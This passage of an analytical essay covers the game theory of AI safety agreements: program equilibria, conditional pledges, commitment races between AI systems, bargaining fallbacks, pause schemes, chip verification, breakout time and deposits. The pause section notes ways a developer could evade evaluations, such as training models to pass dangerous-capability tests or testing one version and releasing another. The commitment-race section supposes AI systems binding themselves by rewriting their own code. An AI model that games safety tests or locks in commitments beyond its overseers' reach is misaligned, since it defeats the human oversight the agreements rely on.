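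But FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with everyone, so FairBot gets 3 when it could have had 4. PrudentBot corrects this by adding a second test. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. The second proof needs a slightly stronger system of logic. Proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires showing that FairBot will never find a false proof of DefectBot's cooperation, and a system of this sort can't prove its own consistency.

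With the payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma table, the program in each row and the program in each column get:

| | DefectBot | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| PrudentBot | 1, 1 | 4, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

FairBot and PrudentBot never get 0, but they never get DefectBot to cooperate either. DefectBot ignores what it reads, so no opponent can influence it. A conditional program can only have an effect while the other developer is still choosing what to submit. A developer that expects to meet PrudentBot gets 3 by submitting FairBot or PrudentBot and 1 by submitting DefectBot. In this table, PrudentBot does at least as well as DefectBot against every opponent. But no program is best against all possible opponents, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes it.

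PrudentBot takes advantage of a developer that restrains itself unconditionally, much as B did earlier when A held back on principle. Barasz and colleagues defend this by noting that people feel no obligation to return a favour to something that would have behaved the same way regardless. Their example is a cold virus that "cooperates" by not making its host sicker. The analogy is weaker for a company that holds back out of moral conviction, but such a company should still expect some rivals to reason like PrudentBot.

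Asked whether their results imply that rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet". The proofs might take impossibly long to find, although *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* gives versions for programs that can search only a limited number of proofs. A program can also use less computation by simulating its opponent, with a small chance of cooperating without running the simulation so that the chain of simulations ends. If that chance is 5 per cent, the program gets 0.95 on average against DefectBot, a little less than the 1 it would get by always defecting. Such a program fails PrudentBot's second test because it doesn't always defect against DefectBot. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) therefore relaxes the test so that defecting with high probability is enough.

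The most important assumption for safety agreements is that each side sees the program the other will actually run. A holdout or a party that leaves openly is a DefectBot that anyone can read. A party that cheats secretly shows FairBot but runs DefectBot, and it gets 4. Conditional promises therefore protect the parties making them only as far as those parties can verify the condition. Companies don't have source code that determines what they will do, and Barasz and colleagues say that applying their theorems to corporations or governments wouldn't be straightforward. AI agents bargaining for a company fit the theorems more closely, and researchers have begun to test contracts between AI models.

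### Five developers and one holdout

With more than two parties, a promise has to specify how many others must restrain themselves. Suppose there are five developers, and each one that restrains itself gives up 3 and provides a benefit of 1 to each of the five, including itself.

| Number restraining | Payoff to each that restrains | Payoff to each that races |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 1 |
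| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | – |

A developer's payoff is 2 higher if it races than if it holds back, whatever the others do. Without an agreement, all five race and get 0, although each would get 2 if they all held back.

A minimum participation clause brings an agreement into force only once enough parties have joined. Suppose one of five developers is certain to stay out and the clause requires four members. The other four join and get a payoff of 1 each, while the holdout gets 4. No member gains by leaving, because the agreement would lapse and the leaver would get 0 instead of 1. If the clause requires all five, the holdout blocks the agreement and everyone gets 0.

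Four is the lowest threshold that helps in this example. If the clause required only three members, a fourth would get 3 by leaving instead of 1 by staying, and the remaining three would get 0, no better than having no agreement.

A clause that requires all five developers to join works better when none of them is bound to defect, because each gets 2 by joining and 0 by refusing. Under the four-member clause, even a developer that could easily join would rather stay out, because the holdout gets 4 and a fifth member gets only 2. If four developers are willing to join and think there is a probability p that the fifth is bound to stay out, each can expect 2(1 − p) from the stricter clause and 1 from the looser one, so they should insist on five only if p is below one half.

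Asking for five developers first and settling for four if that fails gives flexible developers a reason to pose as bound ones. A developer that expects the fallback can hold out in the first stage and get a payoff of 4 in the second. If two developers try this, only three are left and there is no agreement. The earlier contests over who is really bound then start again, with developers competing for the position outside the agreement.

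The members can also try to pay the holdout to join. If it joined, each member's payoff would rise from 1 to 2, so the four would pay up to 4 between them. The holdout would need 2 to offset what it gives up by joining, plus its revocation cost k, so a deal is possible if k is at most 2. The agreement would then have to require all five members, since otherwise any of the original four could leave and become the new holdout. If k is higher, the members might settle for something like the naval powers' escalator clause, which let those powers match an outsider's excesses.

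All these calculations assume that each developer's restraint removes a fifth of the harm. Suppose instead that a single racer can cause all of it. Restraint by all five still gives each developer a benefit of 5, before subtracting the 3 it loses by holding back, but restraint by four gives no benefit. Each of the four members then ends up with −3, which is worse than having no agreement. In general, if a lone racer causes a share w of the harm, each of the four members gets 5(1 − w) − 3. This is 1 when w is 20 per cent, as in the table, and falls to 0 when w reaches 40 per cent.

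The value of a pact that leaves out a committed racer depends heavily on what the pact is meant to prevent. If the danger is one uncontrolled system that could threaten everyone, w may be close to 1. The RAND model assumes this, since its shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both. For harms that grow with the number of careless developers, w would be lower, though nobody has measured it.

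When w is 1, a holdout also has less reason to hold out. It gets 2 if it completes the agreement and 0 if it refuses, so it cannot free-ride, and the game is a five-player stag hunt. A developer that still refuses is either bound to race or disagrees about the danger, and the others can try to reduce that disagreement by sharing evidence.

### Matching offers and personal thresholds

Parties can make conditional promises without a shared treaty. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that each country pass its own law stating what it will do for each level of effort by others. A fixed rule would then find the largest set of actions that satisfies every country's conditions, and each country would be bound to its part. The proposal is modeled on the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in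 which American states promise to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only after states with a majority of electoral votes have joined.

In one example, country A offers to cut one gigatonne of carbon a year for every two cut worldwide, up to 10. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 if the world total is at least 30. If A cuts 10 and the others cut 8 each, the total is 34, which meets every country's conditions, so the offers become binding without further negotiation.

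Suppose D is bound to do nothing. The others could cut at most 26 gigatonnes in total, so B and C's condition fails and they cut nothing. A offered to make at most half of the total cuts, so with no one else cutting, A cuts nothing either. D's refusal alone prevents all the cuts, as it would under the five-member clause. But B and C could have added a second step to their offers, for instance 5 gigatonnes each if the total is at least 15. Then A cuts 10 and B and C cut 5 each, for a total of 20 without D. A promise with several steps still protects the party making it, without letting the party that cares least block everyone else's cuts.

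These steps bring back the temptation to hold out, since D can see that the others will do something without it. Heitzig and colleagues acknowledge another weakness, that countries already acting unconditionally have less left to offer. They also tested conditional promises on simulated countries that learned by trial and error, assuming that every country would comply. In a simple game, the countries reached much better outcomes with conditional promises than without them, though not the best available. Results in a fuller model of the climate and the economy were mixed.

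In theory the scheme works well. Heitzig (2025), in *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, considers outcomes in which no group of players could gain by changing its promises together. These are exactly the outcomes that no group could improve on by cooperating separately. But Oechssler (2026) notes in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* that when people play such a game only once, there are also bad equilibria, because promising something doesn't help if everybody else promises nothing.

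Repetition makes the bad equilibria easier to escape. In Oechssler's version, each player makes two conditional promises in every round, one that keeps the current arrangement going and one that offers more if others do too. The second promise is safe because it takes effect only if the player ends up at least as well off as before. Oechssler proves that cautious players who adjust their promises this way reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without hurting somebody else. This holds even when some players don't care what the others do and so never change their behaviour. The rest find the best arrangement they can given that behaviour, though there may be none when w is 1.

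The experimental results are mostly encouraging. *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) reports an experiment in which 195 people played in groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, a player could keep 10 points or put them into a project that gave 6 points to every member. Each player got 30 if all five contributed and 10 if nobody did. If four contributed, they got 24 each and the fifth got 34, so the game closely resembles the five developers' game. In some groups, players simply chose whether to contribute. In the others, each player said how many others had to contribute before they would, and a computer picked the largest set of contributors that met everyone's conditions.

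Over the last ten rounds, players in the conditional groups contributed 93 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent in the ordinary groups. In the last four rounds, every conditional group had four or five contributors. In groups with four, the contributors could do nothing about the free rider, because lowering their demands would have left them exposed and raising those demands would have ended the project.

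In another treatment, each player had a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing from the project whatever happened. Those who would get nothing never contributed, apart from a few early mistakes, and the conditional offers did not change that. The other players contributed 81 per cent of the time in the last ten rounds, compared with 53 per cent in ordinary groups, so they had learned to cooperate despite the players who would not. Cooperation was fragile, however, because their arrangement needed every member. Contributions collapsed in the final rounds when some players tried to free-ride.

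Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, also report higher contributions with conditional promises. When Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos (2019) let people choose how much to give and players knew each other's payoffs, almost 80 per cent of outcomes could not be improved for one player without making another worse off. Gürdal, Gürerk and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Commitments and Cooperation in Public Goods*, found that conditional commitments, made through a mediator, raised contributions. Outside the laboratory, Oechssler helped to run a fundraiser for Ukraine that raised more than €60,000. People promised to give a certain number of euros if at least that many people promised at least as much.

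One experiment found no benefit from conditional promises. In *Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni, 2024), 315 students played in groups of three under five sets of rules, one of which let players promise to contribute if at least one other member did. With this option, players contributed 41 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Casari and Tavoni estimate that more than four in five of those who made the conditional promise would have contributed anyway. People who would have contributed alone stopped doing so, and the share of rounds in which nobody contributed rose from 30 to 43 per cent.

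The design probably explains part of this. A contribution cost 12 points and paid every member 4, 6 or 8, depending on whether the contributor was a small, medium or large player. If the small and medium players matched each other, each got 10 points, less than the 12 they could have kept. Players couldn't make their promise depend on both of the others contributing, or on a particular one contributing. So this promise, unlike those in Reischmann's experiment, didn't reliably protect the person making it. When Casari and Tavoni added a club whose members had to punish defectors, contributions rose to 56 per cent, but earnings fell from 14.8 to 13.7 points a round because punishment cost both sides points.

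Conditional promises may also win less goodwill than unconditional ones. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports survey experiments in ten large carbon-emitting countries in which only unconditional pledges raised public support for ambitious policies in other countries. A frontier developer that wants to influence voters as well as its rivals could take one cheap safety measure unconditionally and make the expensive ones conditional.

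### Racing to commit first

Promising early to race can do harm, while an early conditional promise of restraint does not. In a game of chicken, each developer wants to be the first to commit to racing, and if both commit at once, they get the worst outcome.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap more easily than people. On this argument, an agent that chooses only by expected consequences will threaten others whenever it expects them to give in, and will give in to threats that it finds credible. It therefore gains by committing before others do, and may do so before it has thought the matter through. A commitment counts as earlier if the other agent has learned of it by the time it makes its own decision, so an agent that can predict another's commitment may be influenced by it before the other has made it.

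In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who asks for more than a fair share, but they define fairness differently. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of computing capacity, of which A could use everything and B could use only 50, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, gives each 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could use, about 67 for A and 33 for B. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117, so they fail to agree and both get nothing, even though each meant to resist bullying.

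An obvious objection is that a system clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this. Kokotajlo answers that the pressure to commit early also pushes a system to commit before it becomes wiser. Another objection is that people seldom carry out ruinous threats. Kokotajlo replies that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system might do so by altering its own code, and that concern for reputation may restrain AI systems less. These arguments rest on plausibility, and Kokotajlo isn't certain that the problem is big. The debate is still unsettled. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) first argued that an agent could escape outside influence by not simulating others until it had committed. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now claims only that the proposed solution could keep a small overlap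 between demands from turning into a disaster.

One response is to refuse to reward early commitments. Suppose A announces that it will race against any rival that committed to racing before the talks. A rival that believes this and can still choose gets 0 by committing early and 3 by agreeing to mutual restraint, so it doesn't commit early.

Refusing to give way hurts A when it meets a rival that has committed anyway, because A then gets 0 instead of the 1 it could have had by giving way. Let q be the share of rivals that will commit regardless, perhaps because they did so before hearing of A's policy. If A always gives way, every rival commits and A gets 1. If A refuses, it gets 3(1 − q) on average, which is better when q is below two thirds. But mutual racing could be a catastrophe, which a payoff of 0 understates. If mutual racing is worth −20, refusing is better only when q is below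 about 9 per cent.

Refusing is also never attractive once the rival is bound, so A has to bind itself in advance to a policy it will later want to abandon. That is itself an early commitment, and a rival with the same policy might read it as an attempt to commit first. This difficulty doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, because A would race against a committed racer anyway. The policy therefore suits developers that are confident they aren't in a game of chicken, or that can announce it before their rivals decide.

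### Fallbacks that leave no party worse off

If some clashes will happen, the parties can try to make them less destructive. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies catastrophic conflict between AI systems, published an agenda on this in April 2026. In the agenda's example, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of something. Because each learns what the other has done only after a delay, both may lock in the demand before finding out that the two demands can't both be met.

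Each side could add a clause that withdraws its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But a rival that knew of the clause could safely ask for more, so each might prefer to leave it out. As a remedy, the Center proposes a safe Pareto improvement, an idea Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. This is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, or at least no worse off, whatever strategies they started with. The usual method is to make a clash less harmful while each side goes on bargaining as if it were just as harmful as before.

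A renegotiation program makes the same demands its side would have made without it. If the two sides' demands clash and the other side has a renegotiation program too, it proposes a less destructive outcome and accepts that outcome if the two proposals match. If the other side has no such program, it behaves exactly as it would have done otherwise. In the Center's illustration, two AI systems demand 50 and 80 per cent. If both have renegotiation programs, they still fight over control, but neither sets off the doomsday device that would otherwise have ended their dispute.

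In the chicken table, each developer in effect tosses a coin to decide whether to race, and each expects a payoff of 2. Suppose they agree to share accident reports and keep an emergency line open if both end up racing, which raises each developer's payoff from mutual racing from 0 to 0.5. If each still races half the time, both race a quarter of the time and each expects 2.125, without either having to give up a demand.

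But a less damaging clash makes racing more attractive. If the developers adjust to the new payoffs, each ends up racing two thirds of the time. Both then race in 44 per cent of cases instead of 25 per cent, and each developer's expected payoff falls to 1.67, so both are worse off. The Center recognises this moral hazard and says that a party will join in only if doing so doesn't encourage the other to demand more. It is still working out what that requires. A party might have to make the same demands whether or not its counterpart takes part, or it might have to choose its demands without expecting the fallback, which would be much harder to arrange.

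A surrogate goal is meant to avoid the problem by changing the target of threats. Suppose a company's AI negotiator responds to a threat to delete a worthless digital token exactly as it would to a threat to wreck the company's data centre. If the token is no harder to threaten, the rival loses nothing by threatening it instead, since it can extract the same concessions. If the rival carries out the threat, the company loses only the token. The Center thinks surrogate goals may work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, so a developer could accidentally rule them out. For example, a rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal if a conflict had left no human to ask.

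Two parties may also prefer different fallbacks, which replaces the old bargaining problem with a new one. In 2024 Anthony DiGiovanni and co-authors found conditions under which each party would choose to take part and would end up no worse off than if it had fully conceded. When both demand 60 per cent, this guarantees each at least 40. But the conditions include assumptions about what the parties believe and what they can verify, and the Center wants to relax these assumptions or understand them better. Oesterheld also objects that a fallback better than the parties' default strategies may not be better than every other strategy they might adopt. The Center expects advanced AI systems to use such fallbacks by default, but isn't confident enough to stop studying the question.

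A fallback suits a party already bound to race better than the conditional promises in the earlier examples, because it doesn't require the party to reverse its decision. B can keep its vow never to pause and still agree on what happens when both developers race. B must still be able to make agreements, so a fallback helps neither side if B is a DefectBot that ignores everything it reads.

The Center's bargaining model, which DiGiovanni set out in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), describes how AI systems might come to be bound by commitments. It divides bargaining into two phases, separated by the moment when each of two systems knows which program the other has committed to. Before that moment, each system can commit itself in part or in full, prepare by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit, and open or close the channels through which it learns of the other's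 commitments. Afterward, the programs state their demands and either split the resource or carry out whatever they said they would do if talks failed.

A can defend itself by closing the channel through which it would learn of B's commitments. If B knows that A has done this, B has less reason to make an aggressive commitment in the hope that A will give way. But if both close their channels and commit, neither learns of the other's commitment until it is too late. The model also allows commitments in stages, such as a binding promise to use impartial rules whose details come later. Unlike the program games above, it doesn't assume that the systems have correct beliefs about each other or that they reach an equilibrium, so even capable bargainers can deadlock.

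The model's simplifications limit what human negotiators can learn from it. Every commitment is fully credible and nobody has private information, which excludes bluffing and secret cheating. DiGiovanni expects that adding them wouldn't change the most promising remedies much, but a fallback that depends on checking the other side's program would surely be affected. The model has only two parties, so reputation plays no part, and it leaves out the choices of the humans who build the systems. A reader commenting on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* adds that a clash needn't destroy everything. In the commenter's example, two sides each insist on 51 per cent and punish any shortfall in proportion. Their demands overlap by two percentage points, and each side ends up with 47 per cent, three points short of an even split.

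## Verification, deposits and exit terms for AI developers

A conditional promise protects a developer only if the developer can see whether its rivals are keeping to the condition, and can act in time if they aren't. A pause agreement therefore must specify what triggers the pause, who checks compliance, what the penalty for a breach is, how a party can leave and what ends the pause.

### One failed test stops everyone

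*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed a five-step scheme for AI companies. Developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research. The other developers hear of the failure and do the same with their similar models. During the pause, the developer of the failed model contains it, works out why it failed and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which may need to be stricter than the one that set off the pause.

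The scheme comes in four versions.

| Version | Who checks compliance | What a breach costs | Who ends the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Reputation | Each developer for itself |
| Contract between developers | The other developers | Contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | Damages for breach of contract | The auditor |
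| Legal requirement | A regulator | Fines | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think the shared auditor comes closest to being both useful and acceptable to companies, and they want a legal requirement eventually. (A shared auditor may raise problems under competition law that a legal requirement would not, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025).)

The first three versions don't bind a holdout, and one developer outside the scheme may be enough to cause severe harm. A member that wants to keep working can break the pause and pay the penalty, because in many countries it is hard to force a company to carry out a contract. A developer that cheats secretly can train its models to pass the tests, or submit one version for testing and release another. Alaga and Schuett point out that the version of GPT-4 that outsiders tested differed from the one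 OpenAI released, which needn't involve bad faith but shows how easily such a difference can arise.

A developer could also use the scheme against its rivals. A leader might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold the others back, or a laggard might to catch up. A developer that has secretly decided never to pause does best. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, it gets 4 instead of 1 whenever a failed test stops everyone else.

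Later proposals use a standing limit instead of a pause triggered by a failed test, and they bind governments instead of companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Because the limit always applies, nobody can trigger a pause by staging a failure.

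But a fixed limit on computing allows more capable models as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the limit could produce a model that would have needed nine times as much computing at the start. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient, though such research is far harder to police than a large data centre.

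### Tracking chips, sealing hardware and living on site

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: preventing anyone from acquiring computing capacity outside the control system, finding any that is already outside it, and preventing capacity inside it from escaping. Each measure has what the paper calls an enforcement breaking point, the amount of computing at which it stops working. If dangerous training needs less computing in the future, more parties will be able to break the agreement, and measures that once worked will fail.

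Chip tracking is possible because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Under the draft treaty, governments would follow new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through company records, electricity use, spying and whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would then check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. Training models requires chips to exchange far more data than running them does, so connecting the chips with slow cables is a cheap way to make training impractical. The weak point is chips that somebody hid before tracking began, and Scher and colleagues expect each superpower to assume that the other is hiding some.

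*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that can prove to outsiders what the chip has been doing or block forbidden uses. If someone tampers with the seal, the device disables itself. Rival blocs that don't trust each other's designs could each supply a processor and have the device lock if their outputs differ.

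Such hardware would still need human oversight. Suppose inspectors take apart one finished device in every thousand. If a manufacturer has compromised 1,000 devices, the chance of finding at least one is 63 per cent. If it has compromised only 100, the chance is about 10 per cent, and one compromised device may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model. A government could also report chips as lost in transit and send them to a secret data centre. Security built for commercial products probably won't withstand a determined state, so governments would have to develop stronger security before relying on the hardware.

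They could send people sooner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes the case for placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the companies now, without waiting for better hardware. Scher and colleagues would also put resident auditors in high-risk organisations, interview researchers and keep track of where they work. They put the research staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, few enough to make this practical. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) classes OpenAI and Anthropic as high-risk organisations, which could keep offering existing models but would have to stop frontier research. (Embedded reviewers are also the first step in the slowdown plan of Anthropic's chief executive, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* reports, and six companies have agreed to hire external auditors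 by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).)

The usual reason for refusing resident inspectors is that they would see trade secrets, and perhaps military ones. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot that made some progress on this problem. The auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google couldn't see, without itself seeing the model's weights. However, Google was still part of the chain of trust, and such a test covers only the model that a company presents. Resident inspectors have the same limitation, since a cheat can move the forbidden work to a building they don't know about.

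The draft treaty provides for challenge inspections of suspected secret sites. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, though a veto would be fairly good evidence that there was something to find.

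### Enough time to respond

Finding a breach is useful only if there is still time to do something about it. Breakout time is how long a party that starts breaking an agreement needs to gain the advantage the agreement was meant to deny it. The 2015 Iran deal, for example, aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The condition is

breakout time > detection time + response time.

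If a breakout takes 12 months, detecting it takes 3 and responding takes 4, the other parties have 5 months to spare. If detection takes 9 months, they finish responding a month too late, however good their evidence is.

In AI, the breakout time may shrink while everyone complies. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. The follower gets most of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. It gets less from them as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Suppose both countries pause, and the follower later resumes in secret. Neither has become more capable during the pause, but both have kept adding chips, doubling their computing power every six months. If the follower resumes after a year, it catches up in 8.61 months. If it resumes after two years, it needs only 5.74. If detection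 takes 3 months and a response takes another 4, there are 5 months to spare when the follower resumes at the start of the pause and 1.6 when it resumes after a year, but the response comes 1.3 months too late when it resumes after two.

Gan also works out how much monitoring the countries would pay for. In the main example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful breakout 3.2 and an open race 1. If the other country discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme, and both countries get 1. A country gains by cheating only if the chance of timely discovery is below about 32 per cent. Keeping the chance that high requires more monitoring as the breakout time shrinks, and neither country will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. After 18.9 months, the monitoring would cost more than that. Halving the price of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8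 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

A 32 per cent chance of discovery can deter a country that is still deciding whether to cheat, but a country that will break out regardless would escape detection 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries spent their entire gain from the agreement on monitoring, they would catch such a country in time in only about 49 per cent of cases at the start of the pause. Catching it nine times in ten would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence does, and the countries would pay for less than twice as much as deterrence requires. So in this example, the monitoring that two countries would voluntarily buy is not enough to reliably catch one that has already decided to cheat.

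The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan's assumption that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it may be too pessimistic. In the same model, a leader that pauses for 36 months while the follower cheats throughout falls behind, but still reaches the most advanced stage first after restarting.

The parties can lengthen the breakout time directly. Since growing computing power drives Gan's result, a limit on new chips would slow the decline. Scher and colleagues estimate that without existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. They chose not to propose destroying the chips because that would stop people from using existing AI. The parties could also delete the most capable models and pause at a lower level, because good models help researchers build better ones. But any target for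 the breakout time is partly a guess, since nobody has measured how quickly a determined team could get from the permitted level to a dangerous one.

### Reporting violations or blocking them

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement that governments could build on sealed hardware. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only report their activity, and governments retaliate if they find a violation. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and changing the rules requires signatures from all or most of the parties.

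Verification alone leaves every party with a large stock of unrestricted chips that it could switch to forbidden work at once, so a very fast race could follow if the agreement failed. Aarne and Petrie call this a "compute overhang". They still think verification-based agreements would probably be more stable than agreements that rely on rules built into the chips. A party that detects a breach can respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips, whereas if a cheat secretly found a way around built-in rules, its rivals' chips would still be restricted.

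Their model shows what this depends on. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth W, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that whoever defects first goes on to win, the agreement is stable when

W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 10 per cent, this holds as long as p is below 74 per cent. Suppose quick detection keeps p at 60 per cent under verification alone, but a secret flaw in built-in rules would raise it to 80 per cent. Defecting is worth 0.81 in the first case and 1.08 in the second, so only the verification-based agreement is stable.

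The compute overhang raises d, which makes defecting less attractive to a party that takes the danger into account. It doesn't deter a party that can't change course, and when that party defects, everyone faces the more dangerous race. The model also favors agreements by treating defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. If losing were worth 0.5, the value of defecting under verification alone would rise from 0.81 to 0.99, and the agreement would barely hold.

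### What the draft treaty does about a breach

Under the draft treaty, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, require the government to give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may take "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes on AI facilities. The other members agree not to treat measured protective actions as aggression.

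Members could take much the same actions against any state that tries to build superintelligence, whether it never joined, left lawfully or is cheating in secret. To leave lawfully, a state must declare that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests and give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

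This closes the most convenient route for a party that wants to race, which is to leave legally and then begin. But such a party also gains nothing by leaving openly, so it may prefer to cheat, as Helfer warned about treaties that are too hard to leave. Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They respond by stating explicitly that force is available. But the two countries most able to build superintelligence are nuclear powers, and either might doubt that the other would bomb its data centres.

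### Putting up something to lose

Parties that can't or won't use force can ask for a deposit. In a 1983 paper on credible commitments, the economist Oliver Williamson compared such deposits to the hostages that rulers once exchanged to guarantee a treaty. A deposit can deter a breach after the deal, and it can show beforehand who expects to comply. Williamson also warned that the holder may look for an excuse to keep the deposit, so it should be something that the giver values highly but the holder has little use for.

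Suppose both developers have signed an agreement, and B could gain 1 by secretly breaking it, getting 4 instead of 3. If B posts a deposit D and would lose it with probability p, the expected penalty is pD. The deposit deters B when

p × D ≥ gain from the breach.

If the gain from cheating is 1 and the probability of detection is 0.5, the deposit D must be at least 2. If the probability of detection is only 0.1, D must be at least 10, so a deposit can make up for weak inspection only if the developer can put up a lot. False accusations also increase the required deposit. If the probability of detection is 0.5 but an honest developer has a 0.1 probability of losing its deposit by mistake, cheating raises the probability of losing it by only 0.4. D must then be at least 2.5, and at that minimum an honest developer's expected loss is 0.25.

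This assumes that A discovers the breach too late to stop B from benefiting. If A finds out early enough to resume racing, B gets 1. With an even chance of that, cheating is worth 2.5 on average, less than the 3 B gets by complying, and no deposit is necessary. Deposits are therefore most useful where breakout is too quick for A to respond.

The deposit has to be larger to test intent than to deter cheating. Suppose B has decided to sign and cheat and can't reverse that decision. If the deposit D is 2, B loses half of it on average and ends up with 3, compared with 1 without an agreement. B will therefore pay a deposit that would have deterred a developer with a free choice. It refuses only if D is more than 6.

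An honest developer may also refuse to post a deposit that large. Its money may be tied up in data centres, its lenders may object, or it may not trust whoever decides when a breach has occurred. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be honest or to be planning to cheat, and that 70 per cent of honest developers would post the deposit but only 10 per cent of cheats would. A refusal then raises the probability that B is a cheat from 50 to 75 per cent, and a payment lowers it to about 13 per cent. The earlier limit for signing an agreement that A can't check was two in three, so A's decision would depend on B's answer. A refusal from a holdout is much less informative, because the holdout has already said that it isn't joining.

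A deposit may be too small to deter defection, because a developer that expects to win control of the most valuable technology in history could regard any sum it can afford to deposit as a reasonable price for breaking its commitments. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue, which strengthens large companies' promises more than small companies'.

Chips may make better hostages, because losing them also makes it harder to race. Scher and colleagues mention three ways to arrange this: switches with which each superpower could permanently disable the other's chips, licences that several governments must keep renewing, and data centres in third countries that could seize or destroy them. Their draft uses milder measures instead. Williamson's worry is especially relevant here, because a rival's chips are worth destroying for military or commercial reasons unrelated to any breach,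 and a government that could switch them off might be tempted to do so in an unrelated crisis.

### Leaving by stages

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting a party leave after 4 months' notice, whereas the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires 12. Finke wants members to be able to resume work quickly if they see an outsider catching up, and bases the figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If there were no such outsider, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. The longer notice period in the draft treaty protects the members who stay and allows time to remove the leaver's chips.

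When a party gives notice that it is leaving, the remaining parties don't have to detect its departure. In the example above, a secret breach left them 5 months to spare. If the leaver gives 4 months' notice, keeps to the rules until the notice expires and then takes 12 months to break out, they have 16 months to prepare a response. The response takes 4 months, so they have 12 to spare. If the leaver starts breaking out on the day it gives notice, they have 8 to spare. That is still better than 5, but inspectors should stay until the notice expires to check that the leaver is keeping to the rules.

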